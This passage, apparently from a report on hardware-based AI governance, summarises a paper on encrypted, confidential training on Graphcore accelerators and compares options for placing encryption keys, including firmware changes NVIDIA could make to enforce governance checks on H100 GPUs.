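*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2022) describes an AI accelerator with encryption engines between its PCIe port and its cores. The four engines each process 16 GB per second, which together is enough for PCIe 4.0 at full speed in both directions. The security additions take up less than 1% of the chip. An interposed processor for an H100 would need about 16 such engines, because the H100's PCIe 5.0 link is twice as fast and the processor has to decrypt and re-encrypt every packet.

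A separate security chip on Graphcore's board manages the keys. The parties who supply the program and data verify a signed report on the accelerator, then release their keys to this chip, which loads them into the engines. The program arrives in blocks of up to 1 KB, and the engines decrypt and authenticate each one. A small loader then hashes the program, and the security chip compares the result with the hash in the job's description. The prototype leaves out this comparison.

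One hash covers much more on a Graphcore accelerator than on a GPU, because Graphcore's compiler fixes the whole job in advance, including the order of operations and all data transfers, whereas a GPU's host software directs the work as it runs. If an authority held the key for program code, an accelerator in this mode could run only programs that the authority had encrypted. But the host can reset the accelerator to its ordinary mode, which lacks this protection, so a version for governance would have to remove the ordinary mode.

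With the protection on, training took 3% longer for the largest network in the tests and 58% longer for the smallest. The slowdown on the smallest network was almost entirely because the prototype was slow to program the engines, a problem the researchers expect to fix easily. They tested a single accelerator at reduced speed and did not encrypt the links between accelerators.

| Where the keys end | Who holds them | Trust in the chip vendor | Ease of retrofit |
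|---|---|---|---|
| Interposed processor | The checker, for both sessions | The GPU must protect its session and accept commands only through it | Moderate: new hardware on the link, and NVIDIA's help with pairing |
| Trusted virtual machine | Software on the owner's CPU | High, and the CPU's maker must be trusted too | Easiest for existing H100 servers, but the owner can leave out the check |
| GPU command processor | The GPU, plus the authority's public key | Very high, since the vendor builds the check | Hard: new hardware or at least new firmware |
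| Engines at the accelerator's entrance | A security chip, which receives keys from approved parties | Very high | Hardest: a new accelerator |

NVIDIA could make the first two options much stronger by having the GSP negotiate session keys only with a checker or virtual machine that presents a certificate from the authority, and by making the GPU operate only in confidential mode. This would provide the pairing that the flexHEG proposal calls for. The GSP's firmware already handles key negotiation, so the change might need only a firmware update. The GPU would also have to reject older firmware that lacks these restrictions.
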